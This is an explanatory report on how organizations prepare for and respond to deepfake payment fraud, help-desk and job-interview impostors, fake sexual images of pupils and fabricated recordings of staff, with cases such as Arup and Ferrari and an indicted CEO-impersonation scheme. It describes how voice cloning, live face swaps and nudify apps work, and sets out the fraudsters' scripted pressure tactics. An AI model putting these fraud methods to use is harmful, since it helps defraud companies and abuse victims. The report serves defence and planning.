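# How schools, hospitals, universities and employers respond to deepfake fraud, impersonation and fake sexual images

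## Kinds of incident and the stages of a response

A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Schools, hospitals, universities and employers face deepfakes ranging from phone calls that imitate a chief executive's voice to fake nude images of a pupil that a classmate made from an ordinary photograph. Most crisis plans cover fires, data breaches and ordinary bullying, which deepfake incidents only partly resemble.

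In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He then joined a video call with people he took for the finance chief and other Arup representatives, and on their instructions he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, the South China Morning Post reported. The transfers totalled HK$200 million ($25.6 million). According to Fortune (2024), he had set aside some early suspicions and understood what had happened only after he checked with the head office in Britain. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, and said they had not compromised its internal systems.

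### Four kinds of incident

Institutions face payment frauds like the one at Arup, impostors who want access or a job, fake sexual images, and fabricated recordings that harm someone. These incidents differ in who is harmed, what the victim loses and how much time there is to act.

In a payment fraud, the organization is the victim and loses money as soon as an employee obeys a false order. Most such cases are business email compromise, in which someone posing as an executive, supplier or lawyer gets an employee to send money, now often using calls as well as email. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 a complaint. Some individual losses are far larger. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, reported a loss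 of nearly €100 million at a bank whose chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. In November 2026 US authorities charged three people over an alleged $129 million scheme in which they posed as executives and lawyers with deepfake voices and video, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*. The alleged victims include hospitals and banks, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026). Organizations have only hours or days to act, because thieves move the money through mule accounts, which are bank accounts used to receive and pass on stolen money.

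An impostor who seeks access may phone the IT help desk in an employee's voice and ask for a new password, or use another person's face in a video interview. If the impostor succeeds, the organization loses control of its accounts and records, and the people whose data it holds may lose their privacy. An impostor can get into an account with one call to a help desk, while one who gets hired may work for months before anyone notices. The FBI describes interviews in which the applicant's lips do not match the voice, or a cough is heard but not seen, and it believes that the usual aim is to get into private computer networks. That makes the damage hard to measure in money. The bureau recorded 691 employment complaints that mention AI, with losses of almost $13 million, but it defines employment fraud as a crime against a person who believes they have a job, so the count is a poor guide to how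 many employers have interviewed an impostor.

Fake sexual images are AI-made nude or sexual pictures or videos of a real person who did not consent to them. In a school, the victim is usually a pupil, who may lose her privacy, her standing among classmates and the wish to come to school at all. A picture takes minutes to make and can spread through a year group in an afternoon, and nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, distinguishes between making them, distributing them, and demanding money under threat of doing either. This distinction is useful to schools because a picture on one phone, a picture in a class group chat and a demand for payment each call for a different first step.

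A fabricated recording harms a named member of staff, such as a head teacher who seems to insult pupils or a doctor who seems to mock a patient. That person can lose their reputation, sometimes their job, and occasionally their safety. The damage can happen within hours, often before the employer knows whether the recording is genuine, and the employer must meanwhile answer angry parents or patients. Money is rarely the motive. The FBI has no category for such recordings. The closest is harassment and stalking, where 763 complaints in 2025 mentioned AI in some way.

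### How the tools work

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. It depends on a text-to-speech model, a program that turns written words into spoken ones. Developers train the model on recordings of many speakers, from which it learns the general patterns of human speech. A component called the speaker encoder condenses a short clip of the target into a list of numbers that represents what is particular to that voice. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Zyphra in which the list has 192 entries. The user types a sentence, and the model uses the sentence and the list to generate speech that imitates the target.

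The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a free, downloadable model that can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. A head teacher's welcome video on a school website is longer than that. The smaller version of the model starts to produce sound about a tenth of a second after it receives text, which is fast enough for a telephone conversation. Zyphra's model, also free to download, runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone.

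Clark and colleagues tested how closely cloned voices match the originals, using software that scores the similarity of two voices from 0 to 100. Across 55 sets of recordings in different languages, genuine clips of the same person scored 73.8 on average, and their clones scored 81.2. The clones scored higher partly because the developers had tuned the model against the same scoring software, but they had already reached 79.8 before that tuning. A human listener may also notice things that the software ignores.

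A live face swap starts with the picture from the impostor's own webcam. In each frame, the software replaces the impostor's face with the target's features while keeping the impostor's movements and expressions. It sends the result to the meeting program through a virtual camera, which is software that the computer treats as an ordinary webcam, so nobody has to break into the video service. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* by Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), a team at Brno University of Technology, an impostor needs only one public photograph and a consumer graphics card, and setup takes minutes. In the team's own tests, six volunteers impersonated 24 people over 72 live sessions with two public tools. The tests used slightly more than the minimum material, either four photographs of each target or a ready-made model of the face. The team matched each volunteer to targets of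 the same gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either most reliably spoils the illusion.

A nudify app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake sexual image. An image generator that has learned what bodies look like from a very large number of pictures replaces the clothed part of the photograph with an invented body and leaves the face and background alone, so the result reveals nothing about the person's real body. Other tools build a whole sexual scene around the person or animate a single photograph into a video of a few seconds. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier audit of 20 commercial websites, which asked the user for one uploaded photograph and a click. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online communities that share such tools, also describes bots that charge by the credit and free versions for people who run the software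 themselves.

This ease of use has widened the range of targets. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos that users of the message board 4chan posted over 41 days in early 2026. People who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of that increase reflects where the researchers looked, because a leading site in the earlier studies accepted only celebrities as targets. The 55.8% figure also relies on software that sorted famous faces from unknown ones, which was right in 88% of a small test set. Still, requests on the board for pictures of private individuals outnumbered requests for pictures of celebrities by nearly three to one.

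### How common these incidents are

No one has a reliable count of these incidents. The FBI's complaint center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (about 2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for about $893 million (about 4.3%) of the losses. This was the first year for which the bureau published figures on complaints mentioning AI.

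Institutions lost only a small part of that sum. Investment scams, which mostly hit private savers, accounted for $632 million of it. Business email compromise with some AI element accounted for 135 complaints and $30 million in losses, or about 1% of all losses to business email compromise. The average loss in those cases was about $224,000, nearly twice the average for all business email compromise, though with so few cases one or two large transfers could explain the difference.

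The true numbers may be much higher. Victims often cannot tell whether AI generated a voice or an email, and a complaint that does not mention AI is not counted as AI-related. The FBI points out that all investment scams together cost more than $8 billion, and infers that many victims do not realize how far AI was involved. The inference is weak, since the gap between that total and the reported AI losses would look the same if most of those scams used no AI. Many victims also never report. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives estimates by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. The federation estimates that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, over seven times what victims reported to the FBI, and that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion. The $6.3 billion is also about seven times the FBI's AI figure, so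 the federation seems to have applied the same multiplier to both, and its estimate adds no separate evidence about AI.

The count may also be too high, partly because some people file more than once. The FBI applies the label "AI Related" to any complaint that mentions AI, which includes victims' mistaken guesses and presumably scams that merely advertise an "AI" trading program. The label also covers chatbot text, so the $893 million is not a measure of deepfakes alone. The figures are almost useless for schools, because complainants aged 17 or younger filed only 355 AI-related complaints all year, and a pupil whose classmates are sharing a fake sexual image of her has little reason to report it to a federal fraud center.

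### The stages of incident response

The usual model for handling an incident comes from computer security. The standard guide is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a 2012 version and arranges the work under six functions, which correspond roughly to five stages.

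| Stage | NIST function | Example: a payment order in a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Govern, Identify, Protect | The finance office adopts a callback rule: staff check a request by contacting the supposed sender at a number they already hold |
| Detect | Detect | An employee doubts the call, and a manager declares an incident |
| Contain | Respond | The company's bank asks the receiving bank to freeze the money |
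| Recover | Recover | The company gets back what it can and resumes normal payments |
| Learn | Improvement, a category within Identify | Managers find out why the callback did not happen and change the rule |

In the 2012 version, the team drew lessons after it had closed the incident. Nelson and colleagues want organizations to share lessons as soon as they find them, because recovery now often takes weeks or months. They leave the detailed steps to each organization, which can write them in a playbook, a procedure for one kind of incident that states who does what, in what order and by when.

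Deepfake incidents strain this model, first because the attacker does not need to hack a computer. Nelson and colleagues define an incident broadly enough to include a violation of law or of security policy, so a false order in a cloned voice can qualify. But in all seven of their examples the attacker gets into a computer system or disables one, and their advice on detection concerns networks, logins and log files. At Arup there was no intrusion to detect. The World Economic Forum (2025), which interviewed the firm's chief information officer, drew the same contrast with a traditional cyberattack. The only possible warning was the employee's own doubt, so a company that relies on its security software to open an incident would not have opened one.

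NIST's guide tells organizations to collect and keep evidence for possible prosecution, which an IT department would normally do by making copies. But copying or possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime in the United States, Britain and many other countries, and the ban can extend to an AI-made image of a real child. A teacher who takes a screenshot of such an image to preserve evidence and emails it to the head may therefore break the law.

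The model also does little to address harm to a child. Nelson and colleagues' list of people who take part in a response includes lawyers, press officers, human resources staff and the owners of the affected systems, but not counsellors, child protection officers or parents. They suggest prioritising incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected asset and the effect on operations. By those measures, a fake sexual image of one pupil, held on phones the school does not own, would rank near the bottom. Recovery means restoring assets and operations, which a school can do by the next morning even if the pupil is still at home.

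In its guide, NIST invites organizations to use whichever response model suits them and to weigh safety, privacy and reputation along with security when they make decisions during an incident. The guide does not include steps for responding to a cloned voice or a fake sexual image, so each institution has to write its own.

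## Writing and rehearsing the plan

A small organization can take much of its plan from three free guides, one for companies and two for schools. The company guide is the *Guide for Preparing and Responding to Deepfake Events* from OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its advice on software security. When OWASP (2024) released the guide, it listed four situations the guide covers: payment fraud by someone posing as an executive, impersonation to get into computer systems, false material that damages a reputation or moves a market, and impostors in job interviews. It argued that staff should follow fixed procedures for sensitive requests instead of trying to spot fakes, because nobody has shown how accurate detection software is in real conditions.

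*OWASP security guidance on deepfakes* (2024), a summary by the security company Barracuda, gives steps for preparing a plan. The organization first reviews its procedures for payments, help-desk requests, sensitive data and incidents, and interviews staff in case they work differently in practice. Wherever one person has to confirm another's identity, it uses at least two checks, such as a callback and a code that changes daily. It then decides who oversees the response, how staff report suspicions, how to get false material removed, when to call the police and what to tell the public in each situation.

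None of OWASP's four situations involves a fake sexual image. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy think tank, covers them in *Deepfakes in School* (2025), a single page with a 14-item checklist and a five-step scenario. A school that follows it works out how its existing policies on bullying, harassment, sexting and impersonation apply, updates them, decides what to communicate and to whom, and reviews its response after each incident. None of the 14 items specifies a person, role or deadline, so a school could complete the checklist without deciding who answers when a parent calls in the evening.

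Student Privacy Compass' *A School Administrator's Guide to Addressing Deepfakes* (2025) is a longer toolkit that builds on the Forum's page. It adds an incident response team, a written crisis plan, a way to record illegal pictures without copying them, and two scenarios for discussion, one about a fake sexual image of a pupil and one about a fake video of a teacher. Neither scenario involves money, but school districts run payroll and pay suppliers, so they need the steps for companies too.

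### What the plan has to settle

An organization that already has a crisis plan can update it instead of writing a new one. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, recommends this because an all-hazards plan already outlines the immediate response and long-term recovery. But the first hour differs with each kind of incident. For example, staff should save a fraudulent email but not a fake sexual image of a child, and a bank can help with a fraudulent payment but not with a rumour. The organization should therefore have a short general plan, with the contact list, the log and the rules on who speaks for it, and a one-page playbook for each kind of incident.

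Conduct rules need only small changes. Schools usually have no policy on deepfakes, but their rules on responsible use and cyberbullying still work, according to Teddy Hartman in EdTech Magazine's *Deepfakes in Education* (2026). Hartman works for GoGuardian, which sells monitoring software to schools.

Suspicion should be enough to trigger the plan, because staff rarely have proof in time. In the Student Privacy Compass scenario about a fake sexual image, a pupil reports a picture of a friend. The school supports the friend, reviews its policies and questions other pupils, and finds out that the picture may be a deepfake only at the fourth stage. A playbook that began "once we have confirmed a deepfake" would not cover the first three stages.

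A usable trigger for the plan describes something an employee can see or hear. It might be a request to pay into a new account that comes with pressure to hurry or keep quiet, a caller who asks for a new password but fails an identity check, a pupil's report that a sexual picture of a classmate is being shared, or a recording in which a member of staff seems to say something shocking.

The plan should set a separate threshold for calling the police. Two school leaders, Krause and Wardle, told Education Week (2026) that they bring in the police when they think an investigation is warranted, which leaves the decision until an incident happens. Both school guides recommend agreeing on thresholds with local police beforehand. In the United States, a lawyer should help set them, because some states require schools to report certain crimes and federal law limits what a school may tell the police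 about a pupil without parental consent or a court order.

Choosing a leader is hard because these incidents cross departments. A false order reaches finance, but IT may hold the records of the call, and HR has to deal with the employee who obeyed it. Ben Colman, chief executive of the detection company Reality Defender, argues that no team is clearly responsible for deepfake fraud, according to Biometric Update's *5 key components of deepfake threat mitigation*. He has a product to sell, but the problem is real, especially where the IT department is an outside contractor. The simplest remedy is to give each playbook to whoever must make the first decision: the finance director for a payment, the IT manager for a stolen account, the HR manager for a suspect applicant, the child protection lead for a fake sexual image, and the head or chief executive for a fabricated recording.

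Each leader needs a deputy to cover holidays and to take over if the leader is the target. A head teacher cannot run the inquiry into a recording of her own voice. A finance director whose voice a thief has cloned should not be the only person who can confirm an order. At Wardle's school, the point person is an associate principal, who can act quickly on a report.

Barracuda reports that OWASP recommends dual approval, in which two employees authorize every transaction and more than two authorize large sums. One employee should be enough to stop a payment, since delaying a genuine one until Monday would mean an apology and perhaps a late fee. At Arup the transfers went out over about a week, so stopping them on the second day might have saved much of the money.

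The plan should therefore let any finance employee hold a payment, and any IT or help-desk employee lock an account, without asking anyone. That employee then tells the playbook's leader within, say, 15 minutes, and only the leader or deputy may release the payment, after a callback. The plan should also promise that the organization will not discipline anyone who stops a genuine request in good faith. Without that promise, a junior clerk who thinks the chief executive is on the line is unlikely to hold a payment. Hospitals need an exception, because locking the account of a doctor on shift can cut off access to patient records. A hospital's IT employee should phone the ward first and arrange another way for the doctor to reach the records.

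The contact list gives each person's role, mobile number and deputy, along with the bank's fraud line, the IT contractor's emergency number, the insurer, a lawyer, the police and, for a school, the local child protection service. Many of these contacts have separate numbers for office hours and nights, and the list needs both. Leaders should keep a paper copy at home, since an intruder in the email system may be able to read or change the online directory. Staff can also use the list for callbacks. Someone needs to dial every number a few times a year to check that it still works.

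During an incident, one person keeps a log of what happened, who learned of it and when, who decided what, and whom they called. In payment or account fraud, staff also save the emails, call times and sign-in records. For a fake sexual image of a pupil, Student Privacy Compass advises administrators to describe the image in writing, record how it spread, to whom and when, and not capture it. General advice to "preserve the evidence", which EdTech Magazine also gives, is unsafe if a teacher takes it to mean a screenshot. In the United States, a copy that a school keeps for a disciplinary case also becomes an education record under FERPA, the federal law on pupils' records, and is subject to its disclosure rules.

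The toolkit includes an exercise in which schools draft three statements in advance: one for the first hours of an incident, one for when the school has confirmed a deepfake, and one to close the matter. It also warns schools not to use privacy law as an excuse for silence, since they may tell families that an incident has happened without identifying anyone.

The table below summarizes these choices. The deadlines are working targets for a small organization, but the law may set shorter ones.

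| Incident | First call | Deadline | Evidence rule | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on a false order | The bank's fraud line | Within the hour, at any time of day | Save emails, call times and payment references | Finance director; any finance employee may hold a payment |
| Impostor in an employee's account | IT manager or contractor's emergency line | Lock the account within 15 minutes | Save the help-desk ticket, any call recording and sign-in records | IT manager; any IT or help-desk employee may lock an account |
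| Suspected impostor among applicants or new hires | HR manager | Before the person gets a laptop or login; the same day if they already have one | Save the application, identity documents and interview notes | HR manager, with IT |
| Fake sexual image of a pupil | Child protection lead | Within the hour; the pupil's parents the same day | Describe it in writing; do not copy, forward or save it | Child protection lead, or the head in their absence |
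| Fabricated recording of a member of staff | The head or chief executive, then the person shown | First statement the same day | Save the file or link, the account that posted it and the time | Head or chief executive; the chair of the board if they are the target |

### How prepared schools are

Few schools seem to have such a page, although the surveys cover awareness and training more than plans. In September 2024 the research center of Education Week, a US trade newspaper, surveyed more than 1,100 educators. More than half had received no training on deepfakes or rated their training poor, and 7% rated it good (Banerji, 2024, *Why Schools Need to Wake Up to the Threat of AI 'Deepfakes'*). The center ran a new survey two years later, and many educators were still not well informed about the risk (Banerji, 2026, *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*).

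Pupils are often unsure where to report a deepfake. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an advocacy group for online civil liberties, polled 1,316 US high school pupils, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents. It found that 40% of pupils and 29% of teachers knew of a deepfake of someone connected with their school. Only 15% of pupils said their school had explained whom to tell, according to *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit 'Deepfakes.' Are Schools Prepared?* (Langreo, 2024). This is a serious weakness because a school's plan for fake sexual images usually starts with a pupil's report. In the same poll, 36% of teachers thought their school had a fair process for supporting the person in the picture.

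*Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) reports a survey of 500 head teachers in Britain, 49% of whom said they had dealt with a pupil's image being misused, manipulated or used for blackmail. The question could include an ordinary photograph reposted without permission, and Aidos, the company behind the survey, runs a safeguarding platform. Fewer than half of the heads said their process for getting consent to use pupils' photographs covers deepfakes.

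Lucas also describes a case that few school plans will have foreseen, which the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, reported. Someone had taken pupils' photographs from a secondary school's website, turned them into abuse images and sent them to the school with a ransom demand. Such a message could arrive in the general inbox, so the receptionist needs to know the rule against copying and forwarding as well as the child protection lead does.

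The most detailed study of schools' responses is by Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu at Stanford University. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they conducted 52 interviews with educators, police officers, platform staff, legislators and victims, and read documents from four public school districts. *Student Misuse of AI-Powered Undress Apps*, published by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that they could not establish how common it is for pupils to make fake sexual images, but thought it was not overwhelmingly common. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that schools were generally not talking to pupils about nudify apps, and that some had made mistakes in handling incidents. A Stanford HAI policy brief adds that most schools do not train staff to respond and that states have not made clear whether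 educators must report such incidents. Pfefferkorn said in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* (2025) that schools' responses "often make it worse for the victims".

Interviews with 52 people from five groups, and documents from four districts, cannot show what share of schools is unprepared, so "most" here is the judgement of well-informed interviewers. Their view that the problem is not overwhelming is compatible with the 40% in the advocacy group's poll, because the poll covered deepfakes of every kind and hundreds of pupils can know of the same picture.

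Evidence on universities is weaker. Keeper Security, which sells password software, surveyed more than 1,400 education leaders in Britain and the United States, including some in higher education. According to BetaNews' *41 percent of schools suffer AI-related cyber incidents*, nearly 30% reported harmful AI content such as deepfakes made by students. The 41% in the title counts phishing emails as incidents. None of these surveys covers hospitals or companies.

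### Rehearsing the plan

In a tabletop exercise, the people named in a plan talk through a made-up incident. A hospital with 300 employees can run one in 90 minutes with seven people: the chief executive, the finance director, an accounts clerk, the IT contractor, the HR manager, a senior nurse and whoever handles press questions. Someone with no role in the plan, such as a board member, reads out the events one at a time and notes how long each decision takes.

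Suppose the scenario begins at 4.40 on a Friday afternoon, when the clerk takes a call in the finance director's voice. The caller says that a supplier of scanners has changed banks and will cancel a delivery unless it receives $180,000 today. The board member asks the clerk what she does next and which number she dials, then says that a colleague has sent the money anyway. At 5.15 the real finance director says that she never called. Someone in the group must now dial the bank's number on the contact list to find out whether anyone answers at that hour. At 5.40 the help desk reports that a caller posing as a ward manager got a new password an hour ago. The group has to decide who locks the account while the real manager is on shift. At 6.30 a local reporter asks about a missing payment. The group finishes by listing what went wrong, with a name and a date beside each item, and meets for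 a shorter session a few weeks later to check the fixes.

A school district can use the second Student Privacy Compass scenario with few changes. A video appears online in which a Black maths teacher seems to swear and insult the intelligence of pupils. The teacher says the video is fake, and parents call for a resignation. Over eight stages, the school convenes its team, handles the press and traces the video to a pupil. The later stages cover harm that continues after the school has solved the case, when the teacher returns to work and still faces harassment, and the pupil may face a backlash. The toolkit recommends inviting teachers, pupils, parents and police to some or all of the discussion. Schools with less time can use the Forum's five-step scenario, which fits into one staff meeting.

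The case for tabletop exercises rests more on reasoning than on measured results. OWASP recommended them in its announcement, along with simulated phishing, but gave no results for either, and the toolkit's scenarios have not been evaluated in anything published with them. An exercise can reveal a dead phone number or a decision that nobody has the authority to make, but it is much less certain to help a team act faster in a real incident several months later. In earlier studies of security training, quiz scores fell back to their old level after four or five months, and in one study the gain had gone after a month. If memory of a rehearsal fades at a similar rate, one exercise a year is too few, and a 20-minute version every term or quarter would be a better use of the same time.

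### Evidence on staff training

The strongest evidence on training concerns phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California. The system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of about 3,950 and sent them simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds between January and October 2023. In four of the groups, employees who clicked the link landed on a training page. This was either a static page of tips or an interactive set of questions, in a general version or one tailored to the email. In the control group, employees who clicked saw only an error page.

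The trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average, or about five fewer clicks for each email sent to all 300 employees of a hospital. The content of the email mattered far more. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An organization that sent a hard test in spring and an easy one in autumn would therefore see far fewer clicks even if its staff had learned nothing. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

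The effect was small partly because few people read the training. Employees ended more than half of the sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who had finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those in the interactive groups who had not. Ho and colleagues lean toward thinking the interactive training taught them something, because people who finished the static pages showed no such improvement. But employees completed only 15.6% of the general interactive sessions, compared with 32.6% of the general static ones, so those who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

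The hospital system requires everyone, including the control group, to take an annual security course, so the trial tested what these pages add to that course. Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had just taken the course clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier. That comparison was not randomized, and it could detect only a benefit that fades with time.

Other randomized trials have also found little benefit. Ho and colleagues summarize a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which trained staff clicked more often than untrained staff. A trial by Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference. In a later, smaller study by Lain's team, training helped a little, but no more than emails warning of consequences for failing again, so the reminder may be what helps. Older laboratory studies found larger gains, but with volunteers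 who gave the material their attention, in one case for 15 minutes.

None of these trials involved a phone call, so they are only indirect evidence about voice fraud. They suggest that employees give routine training a few seconds of attention, and that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually find someone who believes him. A live caller can also answer doubts and apply pressure, which an email cannot. However, an organization can require a callback and a second person's approval before money moves, while a single click can let an attacker in. The trial measured whether staff recognize a trick, not whether they follow a procedure when they fail to recognize one, which is what OWASP wants training to achieve. The result is therefore a reason to doubt courses on spotting fakes, but it doesn't prove that courses on procedure work better.

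According to Barracuda, OWASP's minimum content for training covers what deepfakes are, what to do if one seems to target you, what to do if you are the person shown, and where to report them. A small organization can cover that in a few minutes and spend the rest of the time on employees' power to stop a payment and the number to call. It can then test the procedure by having someone phone the finance office with an urgent false request and counting how many employees make the callback. Staff should know that such tests happen and that the results will not affect their jobs, as UC San Diego Health assured its own employees. A finance office of six people is too small to show whether the training worked, but the organization can use each missed callback to find a step to fix.

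## Checking a payment request that comes in a familiar voice or face

Before fraudsters send an employee a false payment order in the chief executive's voice, they have usually shown or told the employee other things to make the order plausible. On 5 November 2026 US prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment that describes these preparations in unusual detail. It charges Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit with wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Prosecutors allege that between July 2024 and February 2026 the three men and their accomplices posed as chief executives and lawyers, targeted thousands of companies and took about $129 million.

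Police in Spain and Britain arrested the three between June and September 2026. Extradition requests are pending, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). (The US government has called AI "super intelligence" since a presidential order, as Information Age explains.) No court has tested the allegations, and Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges, as Heaton (2026) reports in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*.

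### How the fraud reaches an employee

Fraudsters research their target before making contact. *Why Your Next "Urgent Call from the CEO" Might Be Synthetic*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, describes callers who collect recordings from earnings calls, podcasts and social media, and who study reporting lines, suppliers and payment processes. They then know whose voice to copy and which employee can send a large sum.

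On 8 October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank received an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a deal. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026), which quotes the indictment, reports that the sender used an electronic signature service, attached a nondisclosure agreement and named an outside lawyer for the employee to phone that day. A message sent through a real signature service carries the service's own address and logo, so a spam filter or a careful reader may find nothing wrong with it. The nondisclosure agreement also gives the employee a reason to keep quiet before anyone has mentioned money.

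A phone or video call followed. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the group often chose people in accounting departments and used AI to copy the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive then referred the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm who was supposedly working on the deal.

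According to Brinsa, the group generally borrowed the identities of practising lawyers at firms that were often among the 50 largest in the world, so an employee who searched for the name would probably find a real person. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the group used AI to look and sound like the lawyers, while Brinsa describes an accomplice acting the role. Few employees know what an outside lawyer sounds like, so a confident manner may be enough to convince them.

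Prosecutors say that Soall, who mainly posed as British lawyers, kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". In it, the lawyer mentions insider trading and explains that the deal must stay confidential for legal reasons because the company being bought is publicly listed. If the employee asks which colleagues know about the deal, the lawyer replies that the chief executive had expected this question, and that the "answer is not yet". The employee then has no colleague to consult, and may feel that asking again would show distrust of the boss.

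The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* advises readers to treat secrecy and urgency as warning signs. This advice works for most employees, who never handle a confidential deal, but it works less well in a company that buys other companies, where real lawyers ask people to sign nondisclosure agreements and warn them about insider trading.

Finally, the lawyer told the employee where to send the money. It went to accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China, according to Greig, and the group then converted it into cryptocurrency.

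An earlier charging document from the US Department of Justice described a similar scheme, in which someone posed as the general counsel, or chief lawyer, of a private equity firm and contacted four companies that the firm owned. The impostor told them about a fictitious internal investigation of senior employees and used the same phone number for all four. Any of the companies could have exposed the impostor by calling the general counsel at the firm's own number, and a warning from the first company might have protected the others.

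### Who lost money and who did not

ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists the losses prosecutors allege for six victims. The table also includes the New York bank.

| Target | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, UK | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
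| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |
| Investment bank, New York | None; staff stopped a wire of about $2.85 million |

The six losses add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. Two of the six were at hospital systems, which pay many large invoices and publish the names of their executives.

*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that an employee at the New York bank believed the callers and authorized the wire, but the operations department stopped it at the last moment. About a month later, the Rhode Island bank lost a similar sum to the same approach. Brinsa notes that the indictment does not explain why the New York operations department stepped in. It might have been a routine check of the new account, a question about the paperwork or luck. The case shows that someone who was not on the call can stop a payment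 after another employee has approved it, but it does not show which check works. There is also no count of the companies that hung up, because an indictment concentrates on the attempts that succeeded.

Estimates of the wider cost vary widely. Fortune (2026) reported that deepfake fraud took $1.1 billion from US corporate accounts in 2025, up from $360 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is more than the FBI's total for all complaints mentioning AI, and over 30 times its $30 million for business email compromise with an AI element. Underreporting could explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the two figures measure different things.

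Heaton cites a report by UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, on the first half of 2026. Losses to CEO fraud, in which the thief poses as a senior executive, more than doubled to £3.3 million, and the average loss per case was the highest of any scam type. Fraud involving false invoices and changed bank details cost more in total, at £18.7 million, so a finance office that checks only calls that seem to come from the chief executive would miss the larger source of losses.

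### Arup and Ferrari

In a well-known deepfake fraud from 2024, an Arup employee in Hong Kong put his suspicions aside after he joined a video call, Fortune reported. Several familiar faces that agree with one another are more persuasive than one, and CPO Magazine's *Hong Kong Video Deepfake Scam Nets HK$200 Million* called this the first known fraud of its kind to fake several people in one meeting. It noted that all of them had a public presence from which the attackers could work.

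Hong Kong police believed at the time that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance and that the figures on screen gave instructions without really conversing. If so, one unexpected question might have exposed them. Asking one is a weaker test now, because an impostor using a live face swap can listen and reply.

The timing of the transfers is uncertain. PurpleSec's *Arup Deepfake*, a security company's account, puts all 15 in a single day, whereas the South China Morning Post described an affair that lasted about a week. If all the money left on the first day, only a check before release would have helped. The first reports, such as Paganini's *Crooks stole $25.5 million from a multinational firm* (2024), did not name the company, and Arup identified itself only in May 2024.

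An attempt to defraud Ferrari failed in July 2024. An executive received WhatsApp messages and then a call about a confidential acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent. According to PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting*, the call ended after the executive asked something that only Vigna would know. Bloomberg, which broke the story, reported that the executive had already noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice, and that he asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier.

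The Ferrari case is a single success, though it is often told as proof that a personal question works. The man who asked was senior, knew Vigna personally and could ask about a recent conversation. An accounts clerk at a hospital may never have spoken to the chief executive, and so may have nothing similar to ask about.

### Whether people can recognize a fake

Experiments on voices and video suggest that people detect fakes somewhat better than by guessing, but not well enough to protect a payment. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024), the broadest review of the evidence on video, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People classified video correctly about 57% of the time and audio about 62%, but the margins of error for both included 50%, the score expected from guessing. Training, feedback or help from software raised overall accuracy from about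 56% to about 65%.

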